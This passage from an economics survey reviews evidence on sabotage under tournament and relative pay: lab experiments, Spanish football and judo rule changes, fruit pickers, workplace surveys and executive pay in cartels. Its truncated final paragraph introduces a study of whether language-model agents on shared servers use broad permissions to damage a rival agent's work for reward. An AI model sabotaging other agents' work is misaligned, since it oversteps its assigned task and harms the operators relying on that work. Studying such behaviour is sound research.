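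These students paid to sabotage others for the status of a higher rank, even though they couldn't earn anything by it. They mainly attacked the person ranked immediately above them, or someone with the same score. Spite explains this pattern less well, because a spiteful person has no particular reason to care about the victim's position. A firm that replaces bonuses with equal salaries but still publishes a league table may therefore keep some of the sabotage.

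Sabotage itself reduced the average score by only 0.4 units. But students who knew that others could sabotage them solved 25.5 items before any sabotage was counted, 3.3 fewer than those who saw the same ranking without the option. The threat thus lowered scores about eight times as much as the sabotage did, and removed more than half of the improvement that the ranking had produced. Students facing possible sabotage did nothing for a whole round in 8 per cent of cases, compared with less than 1 per cent when there was a ranking but no sabotage option.

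Charness and colleagues also report that students who never sabotaged anyone worked less than those who did, and conclude that the hostile environment discouraged them. Another of their treatments suggests a different explanation. Students in that treatment could not harm anyone but could buy extra units for their own score. Those who never bought any finished almost 7 units behind those who did, about the same gap as between students who never sabotaged anyone and those who did. People who do not care about rank probably neither work hard for it nor pay for it. Comparing whole treatments gives better evidence of discouragement, because the experimenters assigned students to them without regard to how much they cared about rank.

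These results complicate the advice to hide interim rankings, because people work harder when they can see how they compare. Hiding the ranking loses that benefit, though the loss is smaller when sabotage is possible. Blurring the results is not enough to prevent sabotage, because people can still tell roughly whom to attack. In one treatment, Charness and colleagues showed students each rival's score with an error of up to 2 units. In a given round, 17.5 per cent of the students committed sabotage, slightly more than when they saw exact scores, and the amount of sabotage did not differ significantly.

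### Retaliation and the fear of being next

Students who had suffered sabotage in one round committed more of it in the next. Charness and colleagues call this blind revenge, because the victims did not know who had harmed them and usually faced different people afterwards. Such revenge could not deter the saboteur or protect the victim. If sabotage makes its victims more likely to harm third parties, harm can spread through a workplace even though the original saboteur gains nothing more from it.

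Expecting to be a victim may have a similar effect. In the envelope experiment, students who expected accurate reports from their rivals also reported more accurately on those rivals. Dato and Nieken (2020), in *Gender differences in sabotage*, studied such expectations directly in two-person tournaments with a real task. Men and women performed equally well, but men sabotaged much more and expected more sabotage from their opponents. When the experimenters gave men and women similar expectations, the difference in sabotage disappeared.

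People who expect to be sabotaged commit more sabotage themselves, and self-interest does not easily explain why. In the simplest models of a contest between two equals, extra output is worth most when the contest is close, so a player who expects to fall behind because of sabotage has slightly less reason to commit any. Two better explanations are that people retaliate in advance, or that they find sabotage more acceptable if the other side is probably doing it too. In either case, an organisation could reduce sabotage by convincing people that their colleagues are not sabotaging them, provided that this is true.

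In an earlier experiment by the same two researchers, which Chowdhury and Gürtler summarise, men won more often in mixed contests because they did more damage. But they also paid more to do it, and on average they earned about as much as the women.

It is less clear whether victims should learn who harmed them. Charness and colleagues cite experiments on burning other people's money, in which people destroy less when they cannot hide it and might face revenge. In other experiments, the chance to take revenge led to long vendettas. Meeting the same opponent again and again also makes revenge possible. Vandegrift and Yavas found that people paired with one opponent throughout chose sabotage less often than people who changed opponents, but they also performed worse, because the weaker member of the pair made less effort. (Choosing sabotage less often need not mean doing less damage in total.)

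Loyalty had mixed effects too. In the flat-pay experiment, students grouped with others from their own school committed less sabotage than other students. But in the treatment where students could inflate their own scores, they did so more when the rest of the group came from their school. They still wanted to beat their schoolmates, but apparently preferred to do so without sabotaging their work.

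### Calling it sabotage

For 12 of their groups, Harbring and Irlenbusch kept the payoffs the same but replaced the neutral instructions with the language of a workplace. The instructions now described an employer and employees, who chose how hard to work and how much "sabotage" to commit.

| Average sabotage per worker | Neutral words | Workplace words |
|---|---:|---:|
| All rounds | 9.5 | 7.1 |
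| Equal pay | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| Tournament | 11.0 | 9.9 |

Sabotage fell by a quarter overall. It fell by more than half when the workers received equal pay, but by only a tenth in tournaments, a drop that could be due to chance. The word seems to have restrained people mainly when they had nothing to gain from sabotage. Harbring and Irlenbusch suggest that their result explains why companies' codes of conduct devote so much space to condemning uncooperative behaviour. But the evidence for such codes is weakest where employees compete for a prize, which is where the codes matter most.

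The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the word "sabotage" from that of the rest of the workplace story. People who imagine themselves as colleagues may treat one another better whatever the harmful option is called. Testing this would require a treatment that keeps the employer and employees but calls sabotage "number B".

### Whether a visible option invites its use

Experimenters tell participants how sabotage works and what it costs, whereas people in ordinary jobs have to think of it themselves. A participant may reasonably infer that somebody is supposed to use it. A student with 30 rounds to get through may also fill in the box for number B out of curiosity.

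Some of the recorded sabotage was probably experimentation. Workers on equal pay in Harbring and Irlenbusch's neutral groups chose 5.7 units of sabotage even though it could not earn them anything. This cost them only about 1.6 Talers, less than a cent. Sabotage also fell by about 2.4 units between the first round and the last, as one would expect if workers were partly experimenting.

Curiosity cannot explain why sabotage rose with the prize gap, since the box was on the screen whatever the gap. The envelope experiment is an even better test, because Carpenter and colleagues ran a version of the piece rate in which rivals' assessments affected everyone's pay but there was no bonus to win. Students in that version had the same opportunity to cheat one another as in the tournament, yet they behaved no differently from students on the ordinary piece rate, where the average assessment was slightly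 more generous than the letter carrier's. No one had presented the option to them as a way to do harm, since counting and grading envelopes was part of the job.

Charness and colleagues considered the same objection. They used neutral instructions, did not recruit their own students, and found no sign in a follow-up questionnaire that participants had been trying to please them. Participants who merely wanted to use every option would also have had no reason to concentrate their sabotage on the person ranked just above them.

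The objection is therefore strong against the absolute numbers but weak against the comparisons between groups. We can't infer much about how many employees would harm a colleague from the 35 per cent of students who harmed someone at least once, because the experiment gave the students a button for it. The share rose to 51 per cent in the group with medals and donkey hats, and that increase is much harder to dismiss because both groups had the same button.

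Participants in these experiments could not lose a job or a reputation, which probably made sabotage more common than it would be in an office. They also knew that researchers were recording their choices, which may have made it less common. The stakes were small, and even Harbring and Irlenbusch's largest prize gap was worth only 96 cents a round. Charness and colleagues expect more sabotage when more money is at stake, and the laboratory results support the direction of that prediction. But a fourfold increase in the gap raised sabotage by only about 40 per cent, so these experiments are not a safe basis for calculating what someone would do for a promotion worth a year's salary.

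## Rule changes in Spanish football and world judo

Almost all the field evidence on sabotage comes from sport, because referees, unlike most employers, record much of the harm that competitors do to one another. Professional athletes also compete for far more than the 96 cents at stake in Harbring and Irlenbusch's laboratory. *The beautiful dataset* (Palacios-Huerta, 2025), a survey of economic research on sport, adds that athletes are experts playing by exact rules, and that being studied by researchers doesn't change their behaviour.

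Rule changes in sport also give economists natural experiments. Spanish football increased the reward for winning in 1995, and judo removed the punishment for a first minor offence in 2009. If competitors weigh what they could gain from sabotage against what they could lose by it, both changes should have increased it.

### Three points for a win

Until 1995 a team in the Spanish league earned two points for a win, one for a draw and none for a defeat. From the 1995/96 season a win earned three. FIFA, football's world governing body, had adopted the three-point rule for the 1994 World Cup, and leagues around the world followed, hoping for more attacking play and more goals.

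The rule changed the value of a late goal, assuming that nobody scores again:

| Late goal | Change in the team's points, old rule | Change in the team's points, new rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| A team that is level scores | +1 | +2 |
| A team that is level concedes | −1 | −1 |
| A team that is one goal ahead concedes | −1 | −2 |
| A team that is one goal behind scores | +1 | +1 |

Suppose a level team can attack in a way that makes it equally likely to score or concede the last goal. Compared with a draw, this gamble gained nothing on average under the old rule, and it gains half a point under the new one. But the new rule also doubled what a leading team loses by conceding an equaliser, so that team has more reason to stop its opponent by any means available.

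Garicano and Palacios-Huerta (2005), in *Making the Beautiful Game a Bit Less Beautiful*, compared Spanish league matches before and after the change. To separate its effect from general trends in football, they also looked at the same teams in another competition, where the incentives had not changed. If, for example, a team's fouls rose from 16 to 19 a match in the league and from 16 to 17 in the other competition, the new rule would account for two of the three extra fouls.

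Teams attacked more. Palacios-Huerta, in *Tras la senda de Galileo*, a later summary in Spanish, reports more shots on goal and corners, but also more fouls and yellow cards, the referee's formal warnings. Managers also started more attackers and defenders and fewer midfielders, according to Chowdhury and Gürtler. The extra attack and the extra obstruction cancelled out, so the number of goals did not change. Teams that were ahead used more defenders, scored less and allowed their opponents fewer attempts.

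The new rule reduced attendance. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta also found that teams that committed more sabotage drew smaller crowds at away games. A visiting team could therefore win by fouling while its host lost the ticket sales.

*The Effect of Incentives on Sabotage* (del Corral, Prieto-Rodríguez and Simmons, 2010) summarises studies from other countries, which found similarly mixed results. In Portugal, favourites scored more goals after the change, while underdogs defended more and scored fewer. In Germany, winning teams became more defensive, and both sides took fewer shots.

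### Red cards for teams in the lead

A yellow card does a team little harm unless the same player gets a second. A red card sends the player off and leaves the team a player short. If players risk red cards more often, they probably have more to gain from the acts that lead to them. Del Corral and colleagues therefore counted sendings-off in the last Spanish season under the old rule and the first under the new one.

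| Sendings-off per match | 1994/95 | 1995/96 |
|---|---:|---:|
| From teams that were losing | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| From teams that were level | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| From teams that were winning | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Total | 0.39 | 0.45 |

The rate nearly doubled among winning teams, which had more to protect. The league had 20 teams in the first season and 22 in the second, so the rates correspond to about 27 sendings-off from winning teams in 380 matches in the first season and about 60 in 462 in the second. If sendings-off are independent, chance would produce a difference this large only about one time in a hundred. The other changes in the table could easily be due to chance. Del Corral and colleagues report much smaller margins of error, but they based them on only two groups of observations, one for each season, which is too few to be reliable.

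Del Corral and colleagues also analysed the matches minute by minute, allowing for the score, the teams and the referee, because teams might simply have spent more time in the lead in the second season. In 1994/95, a winning team was less likely than a level one to have a player sent off in any given minute. In 1995/96, they estimated, a team leading by one goal was about as likely to have a player sent off as a level team. Red cards also became more common in the closing minutes, when a team would have to play with ten men for only a short time.

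The total number of red cards did not change significantly between the seasons, because winning teams received more and losing teams fewer.

Garicano and Palacios-Huerta used 1998/99 as the season under the new rule, to give teams time to adapt. Del Corral and colleagues object that FIFA had by then made a tackle from behind punishable by a red card, so the comparison mixes two rule changes. But the tackling rule's effect drops out when one subtracts the change in one competition from the change in the other, provided that referees applied the rule in both and teams reacted to it in the same way in each. Del Corral and colleagues avoid the problem by using adjacent seasons, but they have no second competition to show what would have happened without the three-point rule.

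### A free offence in judo

A judo fighter wins at once by scoring an ippon, for a perfect throw or a 25-second hold. If neither fighter scores one in five minutes, the fighter with the higher-ranking score wins. One waza-ari beats any number of yuko, and until 2009 one yuko beat any number of koka, the lowest score. Minor offences bring a penalty called a shido. They include kicking the opponent's hand to break a grip, bending back a finger, and stepping out of the contest area.

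In judo, each shido (a penalty for a minor infringement) gave the opponent a score until 1 January 2009. On that date the International Judo Federation abolished the koka, the lowest score, and reduced the first shido to a warning.

| Penalties against a fighter | Opponent's score in 2007 | Opponent's score in 2009 |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Koka | None |
| 2 | Yuko | Yuko |
| 3 | Waza-ari | Waza-ari |
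| 4 | Ippon, which ends the fight | Ippon, which ends the fight |

Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter (2012), in *Evidence from a natural experiment*, compared all 1,422 fights at the 2007 and 2009 world judo championships. They treated a shido as sabotage because the penalized fighter hinders the opponent's attack without scoring.

| | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fighters with no penalty | 66.3% | 42.3% |
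| Fighters with one penalty | 23.7% | 27.4% |
| Fighters with two or more | 10.0% | 30.3% |
| Average penalties per fighter | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| Average time to a fighter's first penalty | 139 seconds | 107 seconds |
| Fights in which penalties made the difference | 10.6% | 17.3% |

The average number of penalties more than doubled. It had been falling between the 2003 and 2007 championships, so a long-term trend towards rougher judo cannot explain the increase. More than two-fifths of fighters still did not use their free offence, partly because about 60 per cent of fights ended early with an ippon. In the other fights, the share of fighters without a penalty fell from 49.6 to 23.3 per cent.

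Only the first penalty stopped giving the opponent a score, yet the share of fighters with two or more penalties tripled. Among fighters who received one penalty, the proportion who received another rose from 30 per cent to just over half. Simple price theory predicts a fall, because the second penalty now added more to the opponent's score, taking it from nothing to a yuko instead of from a koka to a yuko.

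Balafoutas and colleagues suggest that fighters now used their first offence at the first sign of trouble, which left them more time to commit others. This earlier timing can explain only part of the increase. The first penalty came about 32 seconds earlier, so roughly a fifth more time remained in the five-minute fight. If the risk of another penalty in each second had stayed the same, the proportion with a second one would have risen only from 30 to about 35 per cent.

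Another possible reason is the score. In 2007, a first penalty in a level contest put the fighter behind, so the fighter had to start attacking. In 2009, the fight stayed level after a first penalty, so the fighter could keep defending. Leaving the first penalty off the score may therefore encourage fighters to commit further offences, which do affect it.

### Victims and spectators

Fighters received more penalties when they faced opponents with a high world ranking, and slightly more when their own ranking was low. The opponent's ability mattered more than twice as much as the fighter's own, probably because a fighter in danger of being thrown has more use for an illegal defence. This differs from the laboratory pattern in which several competitors attack the leader, since a judo fighter has only one possible target at a time. However, differences in opponents' ability account for only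 about 2 per cent of the variation in penalties. Men and women did not differ significantly, unlike in Dato and Nieken's laboratory tournaments.

Balafoutas and colleagues also surveyed 115 spectators at a tournament in Amsterdam in November 2011. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), respondents averaged 1.47 on wanting to see as many penalties as possible and 4.55 on being happy when an ippon decides a fight. The share of fights decided by a yuko, waza-ari or ippon from an attack fell from 79.6 per cent in 2007 to 75.1 per cent in 2009. Balafoutas and colleagues conclude that the new rule made spectators worse off.

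The loss was probably small, because the share of fights ending in an ippon, which spectators liked so much, barely changed, from 59 per cent in 2007 to 60 per cent in 2009. Chowdhury and Gürtler add that spectators may dislike penalties mainly because there is less attacking to watch, and the survey cannot distinguish between the two complaints.

### What a referee's record measures

Footballers and judo fighters have to obstruct their opponents. A defender who wins the ball fairly spends energy to lower the other team's chance of scoring, which is sabotage under the usual definition even though it isn't misconduct. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta's finding about line-ups is therefore weaker evidence of anything like misconduct than their finding about fouls. The extra defenders do show that teams put more work into preventing goals, the opposite of what FIFA wanted.

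Fouls have a different problem, since they can be a by-product of effort. A player who chases every ball will sometimes arrive late and kick an opponent. This may be why losing teams received the most red cards in 1994/95. The explanation is less convincing for the increase among winning teams, which did not need another goal.

The record also omits whatever the referee did not see or could not punish. In the 2006 World Cup final, Italy's Marco Materazzi provoked France's Zinedine Zidane, who attacked him and received a red card. Del Corral and colleagues call the provocation successful sabotage because Italy then played against ten men, but a count of red cards includes the incident as an offence by France.

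Referees may also have changed their behaviour. Del Corral and colleagues saw no reason to expect this in Spain, where the new rule concerned the league table and not conduct on the pitch. In judo it is harder to rule out. A referee may give a penalty more readily when it doesn't give the opponent a score, which would also make first penalties come earlier. But a second penalty still gave the opponent a yuko, so referees had no similar reason to give more second penalties, and these increased the most.

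Abolishing the koka also made weak but legal attacks less worthwhile. In 2007 a fighter could score by throwing an opponent onto the buttocks, but in 2009 the same throw earned nothing. Over the same period, a first illegal defence no longer gave the opponent a score. A fighter who stopped attempting weak attacks could be penalised for passivity, so some of the extra penalties may reflect the lower reward for effort rather than the weaker punishment for sabotage.

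### Close contests and weaker competitors

In *Sabotage in Tournaments with Heterogenous Contestants*, Prinz, Gürtler and colleagues used betting odds to identify the favourite in 765 matches in Germany's top football division between 2005 and 2008. Favourites relied more on successful tackles, while underdogs committed a larger share of the fouls. Prinz and colleagues suggest that underdogs gain less from honest effort, as weak players may have done in Vandegrift and Yavas's experiment. Underdogs may also commit more fouls simply because they have the ball less. *Dissent, sabotage, and leader behaviour in contests* (2019), a study of European football, also found more sabotage by weaker teams.

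Making competitors more equal does not necessarily reduce sabotage. In British handicap races, the better horses carry extra weight to give the others a chance. Brown and Chowdhury, in a study described by Chowdhury and Gürtler, found that the weights made the top-ranked horse less likely to win and jockeys more likely to bump or block other horses. The promotion model predicts more sabotage in close contests, because one more unit of effort or sabotage is more likely to decide them. Some of the extra bumps could still be accidents, since horses of similar speed run closer together.

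The German and British results are compatible. The weaker side in a match has more reason to choose sabotage over effort, but both sides have more reason to try hard and to sabotage in matches or races whose result is in doubt. Prinz and colleagues found that matches between unequal teams were less intense, and in Spain the chance of a red card fell as the lead grew.

### Stricter rules and more referees

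The judo federation reduced the penalty for sabotage. Other sports have done the opposite, either by raising the penalty or by making it harder to escape. Raising the penalty can shift bad behaviour instead of stopping it. When English referees began to send players off for tackles from behind in 1998, red cards did not increase, but yellow cards did. Del Corral and colleagues take this as a sign that players switched to lesser offences.

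Supervision in American basketball increased in 1978, when a third referee joined the usual two. Palacios-Huerta reports that referees then called over 30 per cent fewer fouls. If three referees noticed a greater share of fouls than two did, the number committed must have fallen by even more. Suppose players commit 100 fouls under two referees, who catch 60 per cent of them, and three referees catch 75 per cent. If calls drop from 60 to 42, players are now committing 56 fouls.

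Ice hockey also added a referee to some matches, but del Corral and colleagues cite three studies in which the number of recorded offences did not fall. If the extra referee raised the detection rate from 60% to 75%, an unchanged 60 calls would mean that players had cut their offences from 100 to 80. If the extra referee noticed nothing new, the same 60 calls would be consistent with no deterrence. The 2019 study of European football found that penalties reduced every type of misconduct it examined.

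### From the pitch to the office

Balafoutas and colleagues consider judo a better model of a promotion contest than football, because a fighter who breaks the rules receives both the benefit and the penalty. A footballer who commits a foul may be sent off, while the whole team shares the win. Some players might therefore leave the fouling to teammates, which would make sabotage less common than one would expect from the team's reward.

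Punishment comes faster in both sports than in an office. A referee stands a few metres away and usually acts within seconds, whereas an employer may never find out who withheld a document. If a firm catches one saboteur in a hundred, doubling the penalty from 1,000 to 2,000 raises the expected penalty only from 10 to 20. Catching ten in a hundred at the old penalty would raise it to 100.

A warning that carries no immediate penalty may also have a different effect at work than in judo. Judo fighters start each fight with a clean record, so they can commit one unpunished offence in every fight. But an employer can keep a first warning on file and count it against the employee at the next promotion.

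## Fruit pickers and chief executives paid on relative performance

Workplaces have no referee to record who harmed whom, so economists have studied relative performance pay in ordinary jobs using employers' records of output and pay, and one survey. Some found signs of harm, but on one fruit farm, workers who were paid to outdo one another deliberately worked slowly.

### A pay rate that fell when everyone worked harder

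Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2005), in *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives*, studied a British farm that changed its pay rules in the middle of a season. At first, the amount a picker earned per kilogram depended on how much everyone in the field had picked that day:

hourly pay = target wage × own kilograms per hour / field's average kilograms per hour

Later the farm paid a piece rate.

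Suppose the target wage is £5 an hour and 40 people each pick 5 kilograms an hour, so everyone earns £5. If one of them speeds up to 6 kilograms, the average rises to 5.025 kilograms. That person now earns £5.97, and the other 39 each lose about 2.5 pence. The fast picker's gain of 97 pence comes entirely out of the others' pay. Under this rule, a picker can take money from colleagues just by working harder, without spoiling their fruit.

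The group cannot earn more by working harder. If all 40 people picked 8 kilograms instead of 5, each would still earn £5. They would be best off if everyone picked slowly, although each could earn more by picking faster than the others.

Pickers gathered on average at least 50 per cent more fruit per hour under the piece rate than under relative pay.

Comparing early and late summer is risky on its own, since pickers gain experience and crops ripen. Bandiera and colleagues also knew which pickers were friends. They found that under relative pay, people picked less when more of their friends were working alongside them, while under the piece rate, friends made no difference. This evidence is more persuasive because better weather or more practice would not produce that pattern.

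Sabotage would not produce this result either. If output had been low because pickers were interfering with one another, those working among friends should have picked more than others, since friends would presumably have interfered less with each other.

### Who could see whom

Kindness gives a picker only a weak reason to spare a friend, because the sums involved are small. In the example, picking an extra kilogram earns the picker 97 pence and reduces each friend's pay by 2.5 pence. Someone with five friends in the field, who cared about their pay as much as their own, would weigh a loss of about 12 pence against that gain, which would hardly slow them down. But if the whole group slows down, everyone saves a lot of effort and loses no pay.

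The farm also grew a fruit on bushes taller than a person, so pickers could not see into the next row. Pickers of this fruit did not hold back for their friends, even under relative pay. Pure altruists would have held back whether or not anyone was watching, so Bandiera and colleagues rule out pure altruism. They conclude that pickers held back only where they could watch others and be watched.

Economists call this collusion, an understanding among competitors to compete less, and Dye had raised the danger in 1984. It also helps explain why the farm's results differ from those of the laboratory, where people often work harder in tournaments than under piece rates. Laboratory competitors are usually strangers at separate computers, whereas the pickers worked side by side day after day, so anyone who sped up could expect the others to complain.

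The pickers' restraint cost the employer as much as sabotage might have. The piece rate ended it because one picker's extra kilogram no longer lowered anyone else's pay, so pickers had nothing to gain from everyone picking slowly.

### Tools that colleagues would not lend

Drago and Garvey (1998), in *Incentives for Helping on the Job*, found that Australian employees helped their colleagues less and put more effort into their own work when promotion incentives were strong. According to the 1993 version of the paper, which has the same title, they sent questionnaires in 1988 to 2,066 employees at 23 workplaces, mostly in manufacturing, and got 839 usable replies.

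People are poor judges of their own helpfulness, so respondents to the questionnaire reported how often fellow employees refused to let other workers use their equipment, tools or machinery. Of the 723 people in the main analysis, 405 answered "never" and 63 answered "frequently" or "very frequently".

Drago and Garvey could not measure the prize gap directly, so they inferred it from pay. They predicted each person's weekly earnings from schooling, occupation, hours, time in the job and similar facts, and treated any pay above the prediction as winnings from past promotions. In workgroups where people had been in their jobs longest, the estimated chance that an employee would answer "never" fell from 51.5 to 41.6 per cent as average winnings rose from about $30 to $63 a week.

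Larger prizes did less damage where the group often met its supervisor to discuss targets, perhaps because supervisors could then see who had helped, and more damage where jobs involved a wide variety of tasks. With both factors included, the chance fell only to 47.3 per cent. A supervisor who notices help can count it when choosing the winner. Drago and Garvey quote a 1956 study of General Electric's management trainees, in which the winners had to cooperate with the others, "but co-operate better than they do".

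Resentment does not seem to explain the lack of help. People who think their pay is unfair may do less of everything, but employees in groups with larger prizes were absent less often. The spread of pay within a group, as distinct from the estimated prize, also had no clear effect on help.

The evidence is still fragile. Unusually high pay may reflect talent that the survey did not measure rather than a promotion. When Drago and Garvey allowed for other differences between workplaces, the effect of the prize remained statistically significant in the whole sample but not in the long-serving groups from which the percentages above come. Withheld help is also a poor guide to how common sabotage is. In their model, helping takes effort, so withholding help saves effort as well as holding a rival back. Sabotage takes effort, so people will probably withhold help even when the prize is too small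 to make sabotage worthwhile.

Among the Australians, the prize had a stronger effect in groups whose members had spent an average of seven years in their jobs than in groups with an average of three, so long acquaintance did not prevent this rivalry. Drago and Garvey suggest that newcomers had less chance of promotion and so less to compete for. The pickers, by contrast, competed for small amounts every day. A picker who stopped cooperating would face the same people the next day, who could still slow down or speed up. A worker who wins a promotion keeps it and may never have to compete with the losers again.

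### Paying a manager to beat the rival

A chief executive's competitors usually work for other companies. In 1990, Gibbons and Murphy thought sabotage unlikely among chief executives paid on relative performance because they have little contact with one another. But a chief executive can reduce a rival company's profit without any contact, by cutting prices, raising output or running a large advertising campaign.

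The owners of a firm may even want this. John Vickers, in *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (1985), and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), showed that owners can gain by giving a manager a goal other than profit, because doing so changes what competitors expect the firm to do. Economists call this strategic delegation.

Suppose two firms, A and B, make the same product at a cost of $20 a unit. Each firm's manager decides how much to produce, and the price per unit is $140 minus $1 for every unit the two firms make. Each firm's owners can pay their manager based on the firm's own profit, or on that profit minus a fraction of the other firm's.

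| What the managers maximise | A's output | B's output | Price ($) | A's profit ($) | B's profit ($) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both: own profit | 40 | 40 | 60 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| A: own profit minus a third of B's; B: own profit | 48 | 36 | 56 | 1,728 | 1,296 |
| Both: own profit minus a third of the other's | 45 | 45 | 50 | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Both: own profit minus all of the other's | 60 | 60 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

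In the second row, A's owner has gained $128 by rewarding the manager for something besides profit. The gain depends on B producing less. B's manager knows how A's manager is paid, expects A to produce more, and cuts production from 40 units to 36, so A sells its 48 units at $56 each. If B had still made 40, the price would have fallen to $52 and A would have earned only $1,536.

A's manager is committing sabotage in the economist's sense. With B at 36 units, A would earn the most, $1,764, by making 42. Making six more lowers A's profit by $36 and B's by $216. The manager makes them anyway because the pay formula counts a third of B's loss, or $72, as a gain. Unlike a firm that raises its rivals' costs, A takes part of B's market without changing B's costs, and buyers get more of the product at a lower price.

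B's owner can do the same. If A's manager is already on relative pay, B earns $1,350 by copying the contract and $1,296 by keeping the old one. Both owners therefore end up in the third row, where each earns $250 less than if neither had used relative pay, and neither can profitably return to the old contract alone. The contracts in the last row pay managers only for their lead over the other firm, so the managers compete until no profit is left.

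No owner would want to begin unless B's manager knows about A's contract and believes it will last, since a secret bonus cannot persuade a competitor to retreat. American listed companies have to publish how they pay their top executives, which helps make the contracts known, but their boards can still rewrite them.

The rival must also respond to aggressive competition by retreating. It does when firms choose how much to produce, but firms that set prices for somewhat different products tend to answer a price cut with one of their own. Suppose two such firms have no production costs, and each sells 60 units, minus twice its own price in dollars, plus the other firm's price. If both managers maximise profit, both charge $20 and each firm earns $800. If one owner instead pays the manager according to how far the firm's profit exceeds its rival's, that manager charges $15. The other firm then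 cuts its price to $18.75, and the first firm earns only $731.

Rajesh Aggarwal and Andrew Samwick argued in *Executive Compensation, Strategic Competition, and Relative Performance Evaluation* (1999) that owners in such a market would rather have managers who are easy on their rivals. They reasoned that shareholders would avoid strong performance incentives where competition was already fierce, so as not to make it fiercer. In data on American executives, they found that pay did depend less on performance in more competitive industries. This fits their theory, but it concerns how boards design pay and does not show managers harming anyone.

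### What cartels did with relative pay

If boards avoid relative pay because they fear costly aggression, they should be more willing to use it when managers are not free to be aggressive. Bloomfield, Marvao and Spagnolo (2020), in *Relative Performance Evaluation, Sabotage and Collusion*, found this pattern in illegal cartels. Cartel members agree on prices or outputs, or divide the market between them, so a chief executive cannot easily start a price war to earn a bonus.

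The study matched records of cartels convicted in the United States and the European Union with the pay contracts of chief executives at 2,026 large listed companies from 1998 to 2014. Of these companies, 106 belonged to a cartel at some point. In an average year, 7.1 per cent of all 2,026 based part of the chief executive's pay purely on the firm's performance against named peers, and 1.5 per cent dropped such an arrangement. The table shows how much more often cartel members did each, after allowing for lasting differences between companies and for changes in each industry.

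| Difference in percentage points | All industries | Industries with few firms | Industries with many firms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Using pay relative to peers while in a cartel | +6.8 | +9.5 | +2.3 |
| Dropping it after the authorities broke up the cartel | +3.5 | +8.9 | −0.6 |

The figures in the last column could easily be due to chance. One would expect this if sabotage explains the other figures, because a firm with many competitors can do little to lower the profits of any group of them. Cartel members also chose peers whose products were closer to their own. Cartels did not affect the use of pay measured against a broad share index such as the S&P 500, which a single company can hardly push down.

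The cartel break-ups are the most useful evidence of cause, because prosecutors don't time them around firms' pay decisions, but there were few of them. Bloomfield and colleagues report that about 2.5 per cent of the cases in which a firm dropped relative-performance pay coincided with the end of a cartel, which is about eight of the roughly 330 cases in the data. A few unrelated decisions could have changed the result considerably.

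Cartel membership predicted relative pay in the following year but not in the year before. This is evidence against the reverse explanation, that relative pay made managers fight too hard and their firms formed cartels to make peace. Bloomfield and colleagues also checked whether cartel members had more reason to use relative pay because they shared more luck with their peers, but the firms' share prices moved with those of their peers to about the same degree inside and outside the cartel.

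Boards could have adjusted pay to a cartel even though cartels are secret and illegal. In 35 per cent of the European cases, the published decisions mention that large shareholders knew about the cartel. Even boards that did not know could have adjusted pay by trying relative pay and keeping it where profits held up.

A harder problem is that relative pay gives managers more reason to cheat on a cartel. In the example of A and B, the two firms could agree to make 30 units each, sell them at $80 and earn $1,800 apiece. A manager paid on profit alone could raise the firm's profit by an eighth, to $2,025, by secretly making 45. For a manager paid on the firm's profit minus a third of the other firm's, the best way to cheat is to make 50, which raises that figure by a third, from 1,200 to 1,600. A cartel that allows such contracts therefore needs some other way to stop its members from cheating.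 Bloomfield and colleagues assume that cartels have one, or at least that they can make it costlier for a firm to change its strategy alone.

### Sabotage in company accounts

None of this evidence directly shows a chief executive sabotaging a rival. To look for sabotage, Bloomfield and colleagues used four ratios from company accounts as signs of aggressive competition: sales to assets, total costs to assets, spending to sales, and advertising to assets. A firm that floods the market should have higher sales and costs relative to its assets, and should spend more for each dollar of revenue.

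All four ratios were higher in firms outside cartels when the chief executive's pay depended on named peers. They were no higher when pay depended on a broad index, or when the firm belonged to a cartel. The contrast fits the theory well, but the ratios describe only the supposed saboteur, not its victims. A company that has just opened new shops will also have higher sales and costs, and some advertising brings new customers to the whole industry. Boards may also choose relative pay when they are already planning to expand. Bloomfield and colleagues accept most of these limits and call their results suggestive.

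Share prices are a more direct measure because they reflect the harm to the victim. Bloomfield, Heinle and Timmermans, in *Relative Performance Evaluation and Strategic Peer-Harming Disclosures*, studied firms that judge their chief executives by how the firm's shares perform against its peers'. These firms routinely published information that lowered their peers' share prices, sometimes naming them. The disclosures seemed to target the companies whose losses would help the chief executive most, which is hard to explain as ordinary openness.

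The victims' share prices did not recover, so the information was probably true. It left investors better informed, even if somebody published it to collect a bonus. A firm could not prevent such disclosures by punishing lies.

Christoph Feichter, Frank Moers and Oscar Timmermans examined competition for customers in *Relative Performance Evaluation and Competitive Aggressiveness* (2022) and also found that firms behave more aggressively towards rivals when executives' pay depends on beating them. In *Crushing the Competition*, Bongioanni, Pellegrino and Shen (2025) cite this work for the theoretical prediction that relative pay encourages sabotage. Their examples are price undercutting and product imitation, which competition authorities normally hope to see from firms.

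### Why the effect on prices is small

Bongioanni and colleagues then asked how much this affects the economy. They used more than 350,000 executive pay contracts to work out how much the managers of each large American company gain when a particular competitor loses. The number of listed companies with some form of relative pay for executives rose from fewer than 200 in 2006 to more than 550 in 2017.

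Most of these contracts give executives little reason to attack anyone. Only about a tenth of all performance goals between 2006 and 2021 were relative. Roughly 40 per cent of the firms with relative pay in 2021 compared themselves only with a share index, and harming one competitor barely moves an index. Another quarter named their competitors but gave the comparison less than a fifth of the weight in their contracts.

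Bongioanni and colleagues put these weights into a model of competition between the companies and compared outcomes with and without relative pay. With relative pay, buyers were about 0.1 per cent better off and company profits were about 0.1 per cent lower. Putting more weight on relative goals roughly doubled the total benefit. Much of the cost fell on smaller firms that did not use relative pay, because the companies that did were mostly large and produced more at the smaller firms' expense.

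These are simulations that assume managers respond to their contracts exactly as the formulas imply. The fruit pickers' pay formula gave each of them a reason to work faster than the others, but where they could see one another, they in effect agreed to ignore that incentive.

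## Language-model agents paid for beating a peer on shared servers

Unlike the fruit pickers, language-model agents that companies run on the same servers usually have no history with one another. Each agent often has permission to change far more than its assigned work. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) tested whether agents would use that permission to damage each other's work when their reward depended on outperforming the other.

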